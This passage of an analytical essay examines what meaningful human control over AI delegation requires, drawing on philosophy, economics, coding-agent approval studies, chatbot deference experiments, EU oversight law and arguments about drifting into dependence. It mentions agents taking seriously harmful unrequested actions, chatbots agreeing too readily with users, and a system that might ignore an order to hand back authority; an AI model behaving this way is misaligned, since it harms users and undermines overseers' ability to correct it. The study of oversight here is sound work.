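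The philosophers intend tracing to ensure that some people are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, not just to identify someone to blame afterwards. But the formal condition requires only understanding. A designer may understand the system perfectly but have no right to change how the hospital uses it, while the board may have that right but not understand the system. Meaningful human control can therefore exist even when nobody has full control over the delegation.

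### What people need in order to act

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably reach them, and they list four requirements for it. People must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working control loop, in which they repeatedly sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. They need enough variety in their responses to deal with whatever disturbs their plans, an idea from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks this variety, and so does a thermostat that takes the temperature once a year. Finally, the parts of the system must pursue goals that fit the overall goal.

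Suppose a hospital board wants its diagnostic AI system to miss few cancers without leading to too many needless biopsies. The board must be able to revise that balance later. It needs figures on missed cancers and biopsies, people who can interpret them, and access to the system's settings. If the system fails only on children and the board can only turn it on or off, the board lacks variety in its responses, because it must either accept bad diagnoses for children or withdraw the system for everyone. If the supplier tunes the system to minimise lawsuits, the supplier's goal differs from the board's.

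These requirements also cover cases where people lose control but no machine gains it. One example in the paper is a court overwhelmed by fake evidence that people generated with AI. The table's last column gives a smaller example, in which the system has an answer in only 90% of cases. Most of the authority the overworked doctor loses goes to the system, but the share of cases that nobody decides rises from 2% to 8%.

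By Chin and colleagues' definition, a hospital is in control if it reliably gets the results it wants and can change what it wants, even if it can't direct the AI itself. This makes their concept broader than control over delegation. Both concepts apply if the hospital decides it wants to do the diagnosing itself. If it can no longer make that a realistic goal, it has lost the ability to set goals in one area, which the paper counts as a partial loss of control.

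### Where the accounts disagree

A doctor who can overrule the system but never knows when to has only formal authority in the economic model, because E is zero. The doctor's control loop includes a way to intervene but no useful sensing. The decide-to-delegate model is harder to apply, because the delegation can still be overridden and the board may have been well informed when it chose the system. The tracking and tracing conditions could also be met if the system responds to the right reasons and somebody else understands it. The sensible conclusion is that the hospital might be in control, but this doctor is not.

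An uninformed veto can have some value if the doctor uses it to demand evidence. In a variation on their model, Aghion and Tirole let the supervisor refuse every proposal until the subordinate has shown that it isn't the disastrous one. This works only with what they call hard information, which the supervisor can verify. For example, the doctor could insist on a laboratory result that rules out the most dangerous alternative, but a fluent explanation that the doctor can't check would not be enough.

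The doctor may also lack the skill to step in, not just the time. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) object that theories of meaningful human control treat people's capacity to take over as stable and always available. They separate attention, which a person can recover within a working session, from competence, which takes weeks to years to build or lose. A doctor could be fully alert and still not know what to do. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but an emergency doesn't give them that time. The paper offers a theory and no new experiment. Its objection is only partly fair to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who want research into whether users can do their part, and training and licensing where they can't, but it applies more strongly to a right that exists only in principle.

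Suppose a doctor knows that they overrule the system too often and asks the hospital to disable their "reject" button for a year. The doctor can't override the system during that year, even though they chose this freely and with good information. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss two similar cases. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result, and a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the earlier choice to drink. But these examples establish responsibility, which is different from control, since the drunk driver is to blame for having given up control.

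Whether the doctor is still in control during the year depends partly on whether the system would respond to the reasons the doctor would have on the day, which a coin toss would not do. It also depends on who can end the arrangement. If the hospital can restore the button next month, the doctor has given up decisions in individual cases, but the hospital still controls the delegation. If nobody can restore it, that control ended when the rule was made. Aviation uses a compromise in which pilots defer by default to a collision avoidance system in a split-second emergency but may override it, for instance when the other plane's pilot is plainly ignoring their own system.

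A different problem arises if people can revoke a delegation only by asking the machine. If the hospital's system manages its own access rights, for example, the board can withdraw them only by sending it an instruction. Authority over people can also depend on their compliance. Herbert Simon, whom Aghion and Tirole quote, defined a boss's authority as something workers grant by accepting orders within an "area of acceptance". But a company can stop paying a manager who refuses to leave and can change the locks, while the board has no other way to remove the system's access if it doesn't carry out the instruction.

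A system that has obeyed every instruction so far may still not meet the tracking condition. The board will most want to withdraw authority when the system has stopped responding to its reasons, and at that point the system may not respond to the withdrawal either. It is much better if the board can withdraw authority without the system's cooperation, as a pilot can cut off an autopilot. Tomašev and colleagues worry about agents with a wide "zone of indifference", meaning the range of instructions they carry out without scrutiny, and want agents to question ambiguous requests. That is sensible for most tasks, but a machine should probably comply without question when the right person orders it to hand back authority.

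Even an independent switch may be burdensome to use. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which a supervisor can reverse a decision but only at some loss, as when a legislature impeaches a president. The supervisor will let more mistakes stand as that loss grows. For example, if reversing a decision means a loss of 5 units, a well-informed supervisor will correct a mistake that would lose 10 units and leave one that would lose 2.

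### Control for whom

In all these cases, the people in control might not be the people affected. The program that passed over sick Black patients because it used past spending to measure need was under its designers' control in most of the senses above. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven openly accept this kind of result. On their account, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't obey the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack meets both conditions for meaningful human control, so the attack is a crime committed under such control. They require the system to respond to human reasons but don't specify which humans' reasons. Floridi and Cowls say that "humans" should keep the power to decide, while acknowledging that a small fraction of humanity is developing technology that transforms the lives of almost everyone else. Chin and colleagues hold that every claim about control must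 specify who has it and at what level.

This doesn't mean each affected person should have control. A self-driving car should obey a public authority's traffic laws, even if its passenger would interpret them differently. Likewise, no single patient should set the threshold for everyone's scans. Patients can still reasonably want a regulator who represents them or the right to refuse.

The economic model helps explain why they may not get these. In Aghion and Tirole's version, a supervisor gives up decisions that matter little to the supervisor and a great deal to the subordinate, but only because the subordinate might otherwise refuse to take part. If the subordinate had no alternative, the supervisor would keep every decision. Many people affected by AI systems, such as patients with only one hospital nearby, are in roughly this position. They can't bargain for control by threatening to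 leave, so they are likely to get it only if the law requires it or someone feels morally obliged to give it to them.

### Whether more control is always better

In *A new control problem* (2022), the philosopher Sven Nyholm lists five aspects of control: whether a thing follows a person's values or instructions, how well the person understands it, whether they can monitor it, how precisely and easily they can intervene, and whether they can change or stop it. Control can also be direct or indirect, and more or less robust when conditions change. Different people may have different aspects of control over the same thing, so "more control" can mean several things, some of them undesirable.

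One example, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, is a self-driving car that obeys every spoken order. If a passenger shouts "stop" on a motorway, the car stops and causes a crash. The passenger has more direct control than in a car that would pull over first, but is less safe. This is a good objection to maximising control over each movement, because the passenger also wants to arrive alive, and a car that sometimes overrides an order can serve that goal better. The objection doesn't apply to control over whether to use such a car at all.

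Nyholm also argues that control over another person is usually bad in itself. He doubts that robots will become persons, but thinks that complete control over a very humanlike robot could symbolise one person's control of another. Giving up control might be unsafe, so he would prefer that people not build such robots without a strong reason. The symbolic worry hardly applies to a program that reads scans. Control over people is also not always wrong. Hospitals, for example, properly tell surgeons which operations they may perform. If machines turned out to be persons, the objection would be far more serious and would concern their interests as well as human ones.

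His positive argument, which matters more for delegation, starts from the value many philosophers place on self-control for its own sake. When a person or an organisation uses an AI system to pursue their own goals, the system can be an extension of their agency, and controlling it is then a form of self-control. On this view, a hospital that no longer governs its own diagnoses has lost something even if its patients do well. This gives people a reason to keep control even if the system outperforms them, though not everyone will think the loss important, and a patient might reasonably prefer the better diagnosis.

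A supervisor can exercise control by choosing not to intervene. Aghion and Tirole distinguish a supervisor who approves a proposal out of ignorance from one who knows of a better option but lets a minor matter pass, so as to be known for intervening only when it matters. The hospital's records would show "approved" in both cases, but the second supervisor was exercising control and can intervene next time. Giving up control permanently is also an exercise of control, but it ends that control, just as selling a house ends ownership. People can give up only what is theirs, so a board that signs away its patients' right to a human decision isn't exercising the patients' control.

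A free choice can become less meaningful as people repeat it. Margondai and colleagues predict a final stage of reliance on AI, which they call preference inversion, in which people experience their dependence as a preference. They have not shown that this happens. If it does, a hospital might willingly renew its contract for an AI system every year, and we would learn little from its willingness. The renewal would mean more if the hospital had recently run its wards without the system for a month and knew what that was like.

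## Whether people who approve a machine's actions are deciding

Many systems must get a person's approval before they act, which puts them at level 5 of the ten-level scale. An approval is a decision only if the person would have refused a bad proposal, even though every decision is formally theirs. A doctor who would have approved anything the diagnostic system suggested adds only a short delay, even if every suggestion so far was correct.

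We can therefore learn little from the approval rate alone. If 98 of every 100 suggestions are correct, a doctor who reviewed them perfectly would approve 98, and one who never looked would approve all 100. To tell the two apart, we have to know which suggestions were bad, and the simplest way to know is to plant a few bad ones.

### Approving commands one at a time

Some of the best data come from software development, where many people now work with AI agents every day. Anthropic's Claude Code is an agent that reads and edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it used to require the user's permission for each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

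Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so the 97% doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the research company running it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had answered 50 or more requests.

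The overworked doctor in the example based on Aghion and Tirole's model still reached an independent view in 20% of cases. These testers did worse from the start, even though the commands were chosen to be obviously dangerous.

The study has several weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and that probably made them more careful. Habit or fatigue seems to explain the drop over a session, but the people who got through fifty requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Anthropic also sells the product, and an agent that stops less often gets more work done, so the company had a reason to want evidence that the requests were useless. The figure could easily be different among developers at work, but it would have to be several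 times higher for the requests to be a dependable safeguard.

Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those where people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting records from a live database. Flagged sessions are not typical, and a model graded the harm, but the result suggests that people let bad actions through in their own work as well.

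Many users had stopped answering the requests. By June 2026, about half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks turned off. Such a rule can be a real decision about delegation, because someone who has judged a type of command to be safe has no reason to judge it again each time. But many of the rules allowed practically any command. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing the requests by default with an automated check, which had blocked 89% of the planted commands.

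### Watching instead of approving

People who stop approving each action may still be supervising in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

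That is plausible, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) gave a less enthusiastic reading of the same data, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". A typical session has about four turns. If interruptions were independent, experienced users would interrupt at least once in roughly 31% of such sessions and beginners in 19%. So in most sessions, nobody interrupts. This might be because nothing went wrong or because nobody noticed a problem, and the data don't show which.

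People also interrupt for reasons other than supervision. In about a third of cases, they stopped the agent to correct it or to supply missing technical information. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input from them. Some of the shift away from approvals could come from the default setting, which required everyone to approve actions until they turned approvals off.

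On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. This helps if it asks at the right moments, although Anthropic cautions that it may not. But the agent also largely determines which questions reach the user. In about 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and a user choosing among them doesn't see any that it left out.

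Human involvement also fell as the work became more complicated. Among businesses and developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none. Long tasks have too many steps for people to approve each one, and they are also the tasks where mistakes are hardest to see.

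### Planning and execution

Approvals and interruptions don't show who worked out what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The model sorted them into planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

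This is consistent with users rejecting 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. People seem to take an active part in deciding what to do but very little part in deciding how to do it. That can be sensible, since people can still control the goal when they leave the method to others.

People who understood their task better also let the agent do more. An instruction from someone the model rated an expert set off about twelve actions, compared with five for a novice. Of the sessions rated intermediate or above, 28–33% succeeded verifiably, for example by passing tests, compared with 15% of novice sessions. These comparisons were between similar tasks, so people who hand over more of the execution don't seem to have stopped thinking. However, the model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a person whose session goes smoothly may look more expert than they are.

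The 70% figure has similar problems. When the agent suggests an approach and the user says yes, it isn't obvious who made the decision, and a model reading the transcript has no special way to tell. The method also weights all decisions equally, so choosing a file name could count as much as choosing to delete a database. And because the study left out sessions that run without a person, which make up a substantial share of the agent's use, the human share of all planning decisions is probably lower than 70%.

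An execution decision can also defeat the purpose of the plan. One badly chosen command in a plan to free up disk space could delete a year of work, which the user did not decide to lose by approving the plan. The command planted in the test was a decision of this kind, and most of the testers approved it.

### Accepting a wrong answer

Researchers usually divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the machine did not point it out, as the British breast-screening readers did with cancers that had no prompt. In an error of commission, they follow wrong advice, as the radiologists did with invented suggestions. Experiments with chatbots have found errors of commission in ordinary reasoning.

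Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation in both cases.

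People with access to the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. They followed its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was set to be right and 31.5% of those on which it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident than those working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

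Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the machine's answer instead of reasoning for themselves. The 80% figure overstates how often this happened, because some people who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy of about 14 percentage points is a better measure of the harm, though it also includes puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot.

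Trusting the chatbot may also have been reasonable, because participants had no warning that it would be wrong half the time, and a good chatbot usually gets simple puzzles right. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. But a veto matters only when the machine is wrong, and the experiment suggests that people often fail to notice this even when they could work out the answer themselves.

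Two further experiments changed the conditions. In the second, with 485 people, a limit of thirty seconds per puzzle made people less accurate but not noticeably more likely to follow wrong answers (72% with the limit, 75% without). Giving doctors more time may therefore improve their diagnoses without making them much better at catching a machine's mistakes. In the third, with 450 people, some participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% for the others, and rejected fewer of the correct ones. Because the same participants received both the bonus and the feedback, it's unclear which helped.

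How well people supervise depends on how much more often they reject bad proposals than good ones. Someone who rejected half of all proposals at random would catch about half of the bad ones without judging any of them.

| What people were judging | Correct or ordinary proposals rejected | Wrong or dangerous proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers, first experiment | 7% | 20% |
| Chatbot answers, third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 12% | 20% |
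| Chatbot answers, third experiment, bonus and feedback | 8% | 42% |
| Coding agent's permission requests | 3% | 14% |
| Coding agent's plans | 39% | – |

The row on permission requests combines everyday users with paid testers, so it is only a rough comparison. The gap between the two columns widens from 8 points to 34 when people get a bonus and feedback. People can therefore supervise better than they usually do, but even then they accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

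### Asking the machine for a verdict

In all these cases, a person started with a task and the machine proposed how to do it. Some people instead ask a machine what they should want, or whether they have behaved well. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. They used a model to rate each conversation for its potential to lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

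Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software. People who handed over moral judgments nearly always asked directly for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely argued with the answer. Some had the chatbot write their messages to partners or relatives and apparently sent them unchanged. A few came back to say they regretted it because the message "wasn't me".

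Claude Code's users make most of the planning decisions and leave the execution to the agent. People who ask whether to leave a partner do almost the reverse, handing over the choice of goal and perhaps only pressing "send" themselves. This is much closer to what Weizenbaum feared, because whether to leave someone is a choice in his sense and not a calculation.

Often, though, the person had already reached a view and wanted support for it. The chatbot most often distorted reality by agreeing too readily with what the user believed. In these conversations the machine approves what the person proposes, and its approval may carry as little information as a person's click on the sixtieth permission request. The user can come away wrongly feeling that somebody else has checked their judgment.

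People have always asked friends and priests for this kind of verdict, and Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself. They are concerned with whether people end up acting against their own values. That is seldom clear from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. They had only single conversations with one company's chatbot, and two of the four researchers work for that company. Their model's ratings were nearly always within one step of human ratings on a four-step scale, which is accurate enough to compare topics but not to give precise rates.

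Among conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more positive ratings than average. Ratings were lower where users showed signs of having acted against their values, often because those signs included regret. So people's satisfaction at the time is weak evidence that they are still making their own decisions, and training a chatbot on such ratings could make the problem worse.

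### Laws that require a person to oversee

Lawmakers often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name.

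These duties don't apply yet. The first were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the law that July. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and on 2 August 2028 for another. The first group includes AI used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and the second covers AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review. If the hospital's diagnostic system counts as a medical device, doctors there could be approving its diagnoses for nearly two more years before the oversight rules apply.

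A system could give people every ability on this list, and they might still catch few errors. Anthropic's testers could refuse the dangerous command, but nearly all let it through. A coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system under the Act, but the hospital's doctors have the same kind of veto. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either. Shaw and Nave's participants did better when they earned money for correct answers and learned of each mistake immediately, and a general warning probably wouldn't work as well.

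The Act usually requires two people to separately confirm each match made by systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. This should help, but perhaps less than it seems. Two reviewers who each independently caught 13.6% of errors would together catch about 25%.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) analyses how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for preventing automation bias between the providers that supply a system and the deployers that use it. Article 14 mostly covers what the provider must make possible. The provider can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many results a doctor has to clear before lunch and whether anyone tells the doctor about missed errors.

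What the law requires depends on how courts and regulators read the word "effectively". A clear display and a working stop button might be enough if it refers to the design, but if it refers to results, a hospital would need evidence that its doctors notice when the system is wrong. The second reading would make the law considerably more useful, and planting errors would be one way to get that evidence.

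### The objection that oversight rules give false comfort

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks laws like this can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and his criticism can be stated in four steps.

1. The policies allow governments to use faulty or controversial algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them.
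3. So the oversight does not remove the faults that made it seem necessary.
4. But because it appears to, it makes the algorithms look legitimate, and nobody has to deal with the faults.

The experiments support a weaker version of step 2, that people often don't supervise machines well under the conditions employers give them. People's ability to oversee a machine varies a great deal. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment it improved with a bonus and feedback, and in the radiology experiment very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners did. The weaker version is still a problem for the policies if they don't require better conditions.

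Step 4 is harder to establish, because it depends on what would have happened without the rule. If a government would otherwise have rejected the algorithm, the rule did harm by making it acceptable. If the government would have used it anyway, even a reviewer who catches one error in seven is better than none. Article 14 of the EU AI Act treats oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk AI, so Green's objection applies more strongly to policies where a human reviewer is the main protection. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that American policymakers are now making human review their default safeguard for government AI.

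Green proposes instead to move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public could review both. The hospital would have to test the doctors together with the system before the system's diagnoses start any treatment. If the doctors caught few of its errors, the hospital could not use their presence as a reason to install it.

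### Judging plans and setting limits

Another reply to the evidence is that lawmakers and designers have given people the wrong job. In its February report, Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. It warns against laws that require people to approve every action, because they would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. On this view, people should judge the plan, set limits on what the machine may do, and watch for problems.

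There are good reasons to expect approving plans to work better. A plan comes up only once or a few times in a session, so people are less likely to approve it out of habit. It is written in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than the machine does. People also reject many plans, so they are evidently thinking about them.

However, rejecting a plan is not the same as finding a mistake in it. Users might reject 39% of plans because they have changed their minds or want something simpler, and still miss a serious flaw in the plans they accept. That is why the table has a gap in its last row. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that step-by-step approval works badly, but they don't establish that judging plans works well. The company would also benefit if the law didn't require approvals, which is a reason to want independent tests before lawmakers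 accept the argument.

The reply may also depend on features of software. A developer can run a program to see whether it works and can usually restore an earlier version. Anthropic acknowledges that checking results may take much more effort in law, medicine and finance. Doctors would have this difficulty with treatment plans as well as written diagnoses.

Even with a sound plan, the system can take a bad step, so people also need to set limits on what it may do. The hospital could forbid its system to order certain drugs, or require it to refer every child to a doctor. A limit that the software enforces works as well on the sixtieth case as on the first, whether or not anyone is paying attention. But people have to choose the limits well. Many of Claude Code's users set limits in advance that were so loose they hardly restricted anything. A hospital whose doctors are tired of being interrupted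 could do the same.

None of this helps much when somebody asks a chatbot whether to end a marriage. The person is asking for the plan itself, so limiting what the chatbot may do would mean limiting what it may advise. Sharma and colleagues would like chatbots to help people clarify their own values instead of giving a verdict, but the people in their data mostly wanted one.

For tasks with a definite goal, researchers could test the reply the way Anthropic tested permission requests. They could give people plans with a known, serious flaw and count how many they reject. A hospital could use past patients' treatment plans in which specialists had already found such a flaw. If its doctors rejected most of the flawed plans and accepted most of the good ones, their approval would be worth relying on, even if they never looked at the separate steps.

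## When dependence makes it costly to take authority back

Catching a machine's mistakes is of limited use if people depend on it too much to stop using it. Suppose the hospital's doctors review the diagnostic system carefully and find that it has become worse at recognising a common cancer. The board has the right and the technical means to switch the system off, but whether it can do so in practice depends on whether the hospital could treat its patients without it the next day.

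### Dependence, habit and justified reliance

People depend on a system to the extent that they would be worse off without it, and how often they use it is a poor measure of that. A doctor may dictate notes to a speech program fifty times a day and lose only a few minutes when it breaks, because they can type. The same doctor may consult a database of poisons only twice a year but have no substitute for it when a poisoned child arrives. Habitual use doesn't necessarily show dependence either, since someone who follows a navigation app to work every morning may know the route well.

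Reliance on a system is justified if using it is a good idea, whether or not people could manage without it. A hospital can be right to rely on a system that outperforms its doctors and still be dependent on it. It can also rely unwisely on a poor system that it could easily stop using.

Giving up any useful tool means losing its benefits, but giving up one that people have come to depend on can also leave them worse off than before they adopted it. Suppose a hospital's doctors used to get 70 diagnoses in 100 right, an AI system gets 90 right, and after five years of using it the doctors would get only 50 right without it. Withdrawing the system would lose 40 correct diagnoses in every 100. Twenty of these are the improvement the system brought. The other 20 would be lost because the doctors had become less accurate on their own, which the hospital might have prevented. How long the loss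 lasts also matters, since a hospital can borrow staff for a week but may need years to train new radiologists.

### How the alternative disappears

People may lose the skill to do the work themselves. But a hospital can become dependent on AI even if its doctors keep their skills, because it may no longer employ enough of them. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. A clinic that reduced its staff to match would need about 79% more reading time to return to the old method (1 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.79). It might also have ended the rota for second readings and the meetings where radiologists settled disagreements.

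Other systems can also come to depend on the machine. Once diagnoses arrive within minutes, the hospital may book more patients, close beds and buy pharmacy software that accepts only the diagnostic system's codes. Even if the doctors could still diagnose as well as ever, the rest of the hospital would no longer work at their slower pace.

Finally, the old method may still work but leave the hospital unable to compete with rivals that keep using AI. AI developers face this pressure too. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, while its competitor Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Coordination can help here, because a hospital loses much less business if its rivals stop using AI at the same time. But if the problem is a shortage of radiologists,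 stopping together makes it worse, because every hospital then tries to hire the same people.

### A switch that works but nobody can afford to use

Engineers can make machines easy to stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards that include a way to halt models' output in a research job within 35 seconds of an order. This protects against a machine that acts too fast for people, which was Wiener's worry, but it doesn't make it easier for people who depend on the machine to do without it afterwards.

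Suppose 300 scans arrive at the hospital each day and the remaining staff can read 100. A week after switching off the AI, the hospital would have 1,400 unread scans. If the system's fault harms five patients a week and the delays would harm twenty, the board should probably leave the system on while it looks for another solution. The board would then be knowingly allowing the fault to continue, even though it has both the right and the ability to switch the system off. This is Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation applied to a whole hospital.

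### The argument that people could drift into having no choice

A well-known version of this worry comes from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician who killed three people and wounded many others in a 17-year bombing campaign. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read a passage from the manifesto in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil before learning who had written it. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

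The passage assumes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. It then argues roughly as follows.

1. Society and its problems become more complex, and machines become more intelligent.
2. People let machines make more of their decisions, simply because the machines' decisions bring better results.
3. Eventually, the decisions needed to keep society running are too complex for people to make intelligently.
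4. By then, people depend on the machines so much that "turning them off would amount to suicide".
5. So people have no practical choice but to accept all the machines' decisions, and the machines are in effective control.

In this story, people give up power without intending to, and no machine seizes it. Dennett also described a series of sensible steps that ends badly, but he feared that the machines would not be competent enough, whereas Kaczynski imagined machines that are better than people at everything. Step 2 of the argument requires only that machines do better than people at the particular decisions they are given, which is already true of some difficult diagnoses.

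Kaczynski also considered the possibility that humans keep control. In that case, he expected a tiny elite to run the large systems and everyone else to be superfluous. A patient with no say over the hospital's system might see little difference between the two outcomes.

Joy took the passage to the computer designer Danny Hillis, along with Kurzweil's prediction that humans would merge with robots. Hillis replied to Kurzweil's prediction that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That reply would fail against Kaczynski's argument, which depends on people getting used to each step.

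Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous, including robotics, and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. That decision is an encouraging precedent for stopping early, but we can learn little from it about whether a society could give up machines that already run its hospitals, because few people's daily lives had ever depended on biological weapons.

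### From costly to impossible

The last step of the argument is the weakest, because people who can't switch off all the machines may still be able to reject some of their decisions. The hospital could overrule the system for one group of patients, go back to an earlier version, buy from another supplier or phase the system out over ten years.

Suppose switching the system off would do 100 units of harm, changing supplier would do 20, and sending all children to a doctor would do 3. If the system's mistakes with children do 10 units of harm, the hospital should send the children to doctors and keep the system for adults. How much harm people have to tolerate depends on the least harmful remedy that would work, and the harm from a total shutdown matters only if no smaller remedy is still available.

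Someone can depend heavily on a technology without losing control. People on the fortieth floor depend on the lift, and nobody would have built that floor without it. But they choose where the lift goes, and there are stairs. A pacemaker, which sends small electrical pulses to keep the heart beating properly, is a harder case. Some patients would die without one, so step 4 is literally true for them, and the device acts without anyone's approval. But it makes only one narrow kind of decision, within settings that a doctor can change without removing it, so it doesn't control their lives.

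A modern city depends on electricity, but electricity doesn't decide what people use it for. The companies that supply it do gain power over their customers, which is one reason governments regulate them and hospitals keep generators. Patients also depend on surgeons, but surgeons don't usually control them, because patients can choose another surgeon, surgeons answer to the law, and surgeons need other people's work too. Where such protections are missing, dependence on people can be oppressive. A worker in a remote town whose only employer also owns the houses may have to accept almost anything the employer demands.

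So step 5 requires that withdrawal be very costly, that the machine's authority be broad, and that people have no good way to correct or replace it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, options for replacement and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why all of these would stop working.

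Kaczynski attempts such an explanation in step 3. If people can't understand the decisions, they can't tell which ones to overrule, and the easy remedies become useless even though they still exist. The hospital can send children to a doctor only if somebody notices that the system is failing children. This makes step 3 more important than the remark about suicide, but it is also easier to question. People can judge many decisions by their results without being able to make them, as patients do when a treatment fails. They can also have one machine check another. But some results take decades to appear, and two machines may share the same fault.

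Depending on AI could be riskier than depending on electricity, partly because its failures can be harder to notice. Everyone in a building notices a power cut, but a diagnostic system can keep producing fluent answers when it is wrong, and doctors who are out of practice may miss the errors. A hospital might also use one general system for diagnosis, staffing and billing, and would lose all three if it failed. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures could become correlated if essential institutions share the same models. A nearby hospital with the same failure couldn't take the patients.

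In other ways, AI should be easier to replace than a surgeon. A hospital can keep a copy of last year's software and go back to it if the new version is worse, provided the supplier allows this. Going back helps only if the hospital still trusts the old version, and it doesn't help a hospital that wants to stop using AI altogether.

### What happened when people lost access

Italy's data protection authority created an early natural experiment when it blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. Access returned in late April. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used public records from GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, to compare programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France. They reported that output in Italy fell by about 50% over the first two working days and then recovered.

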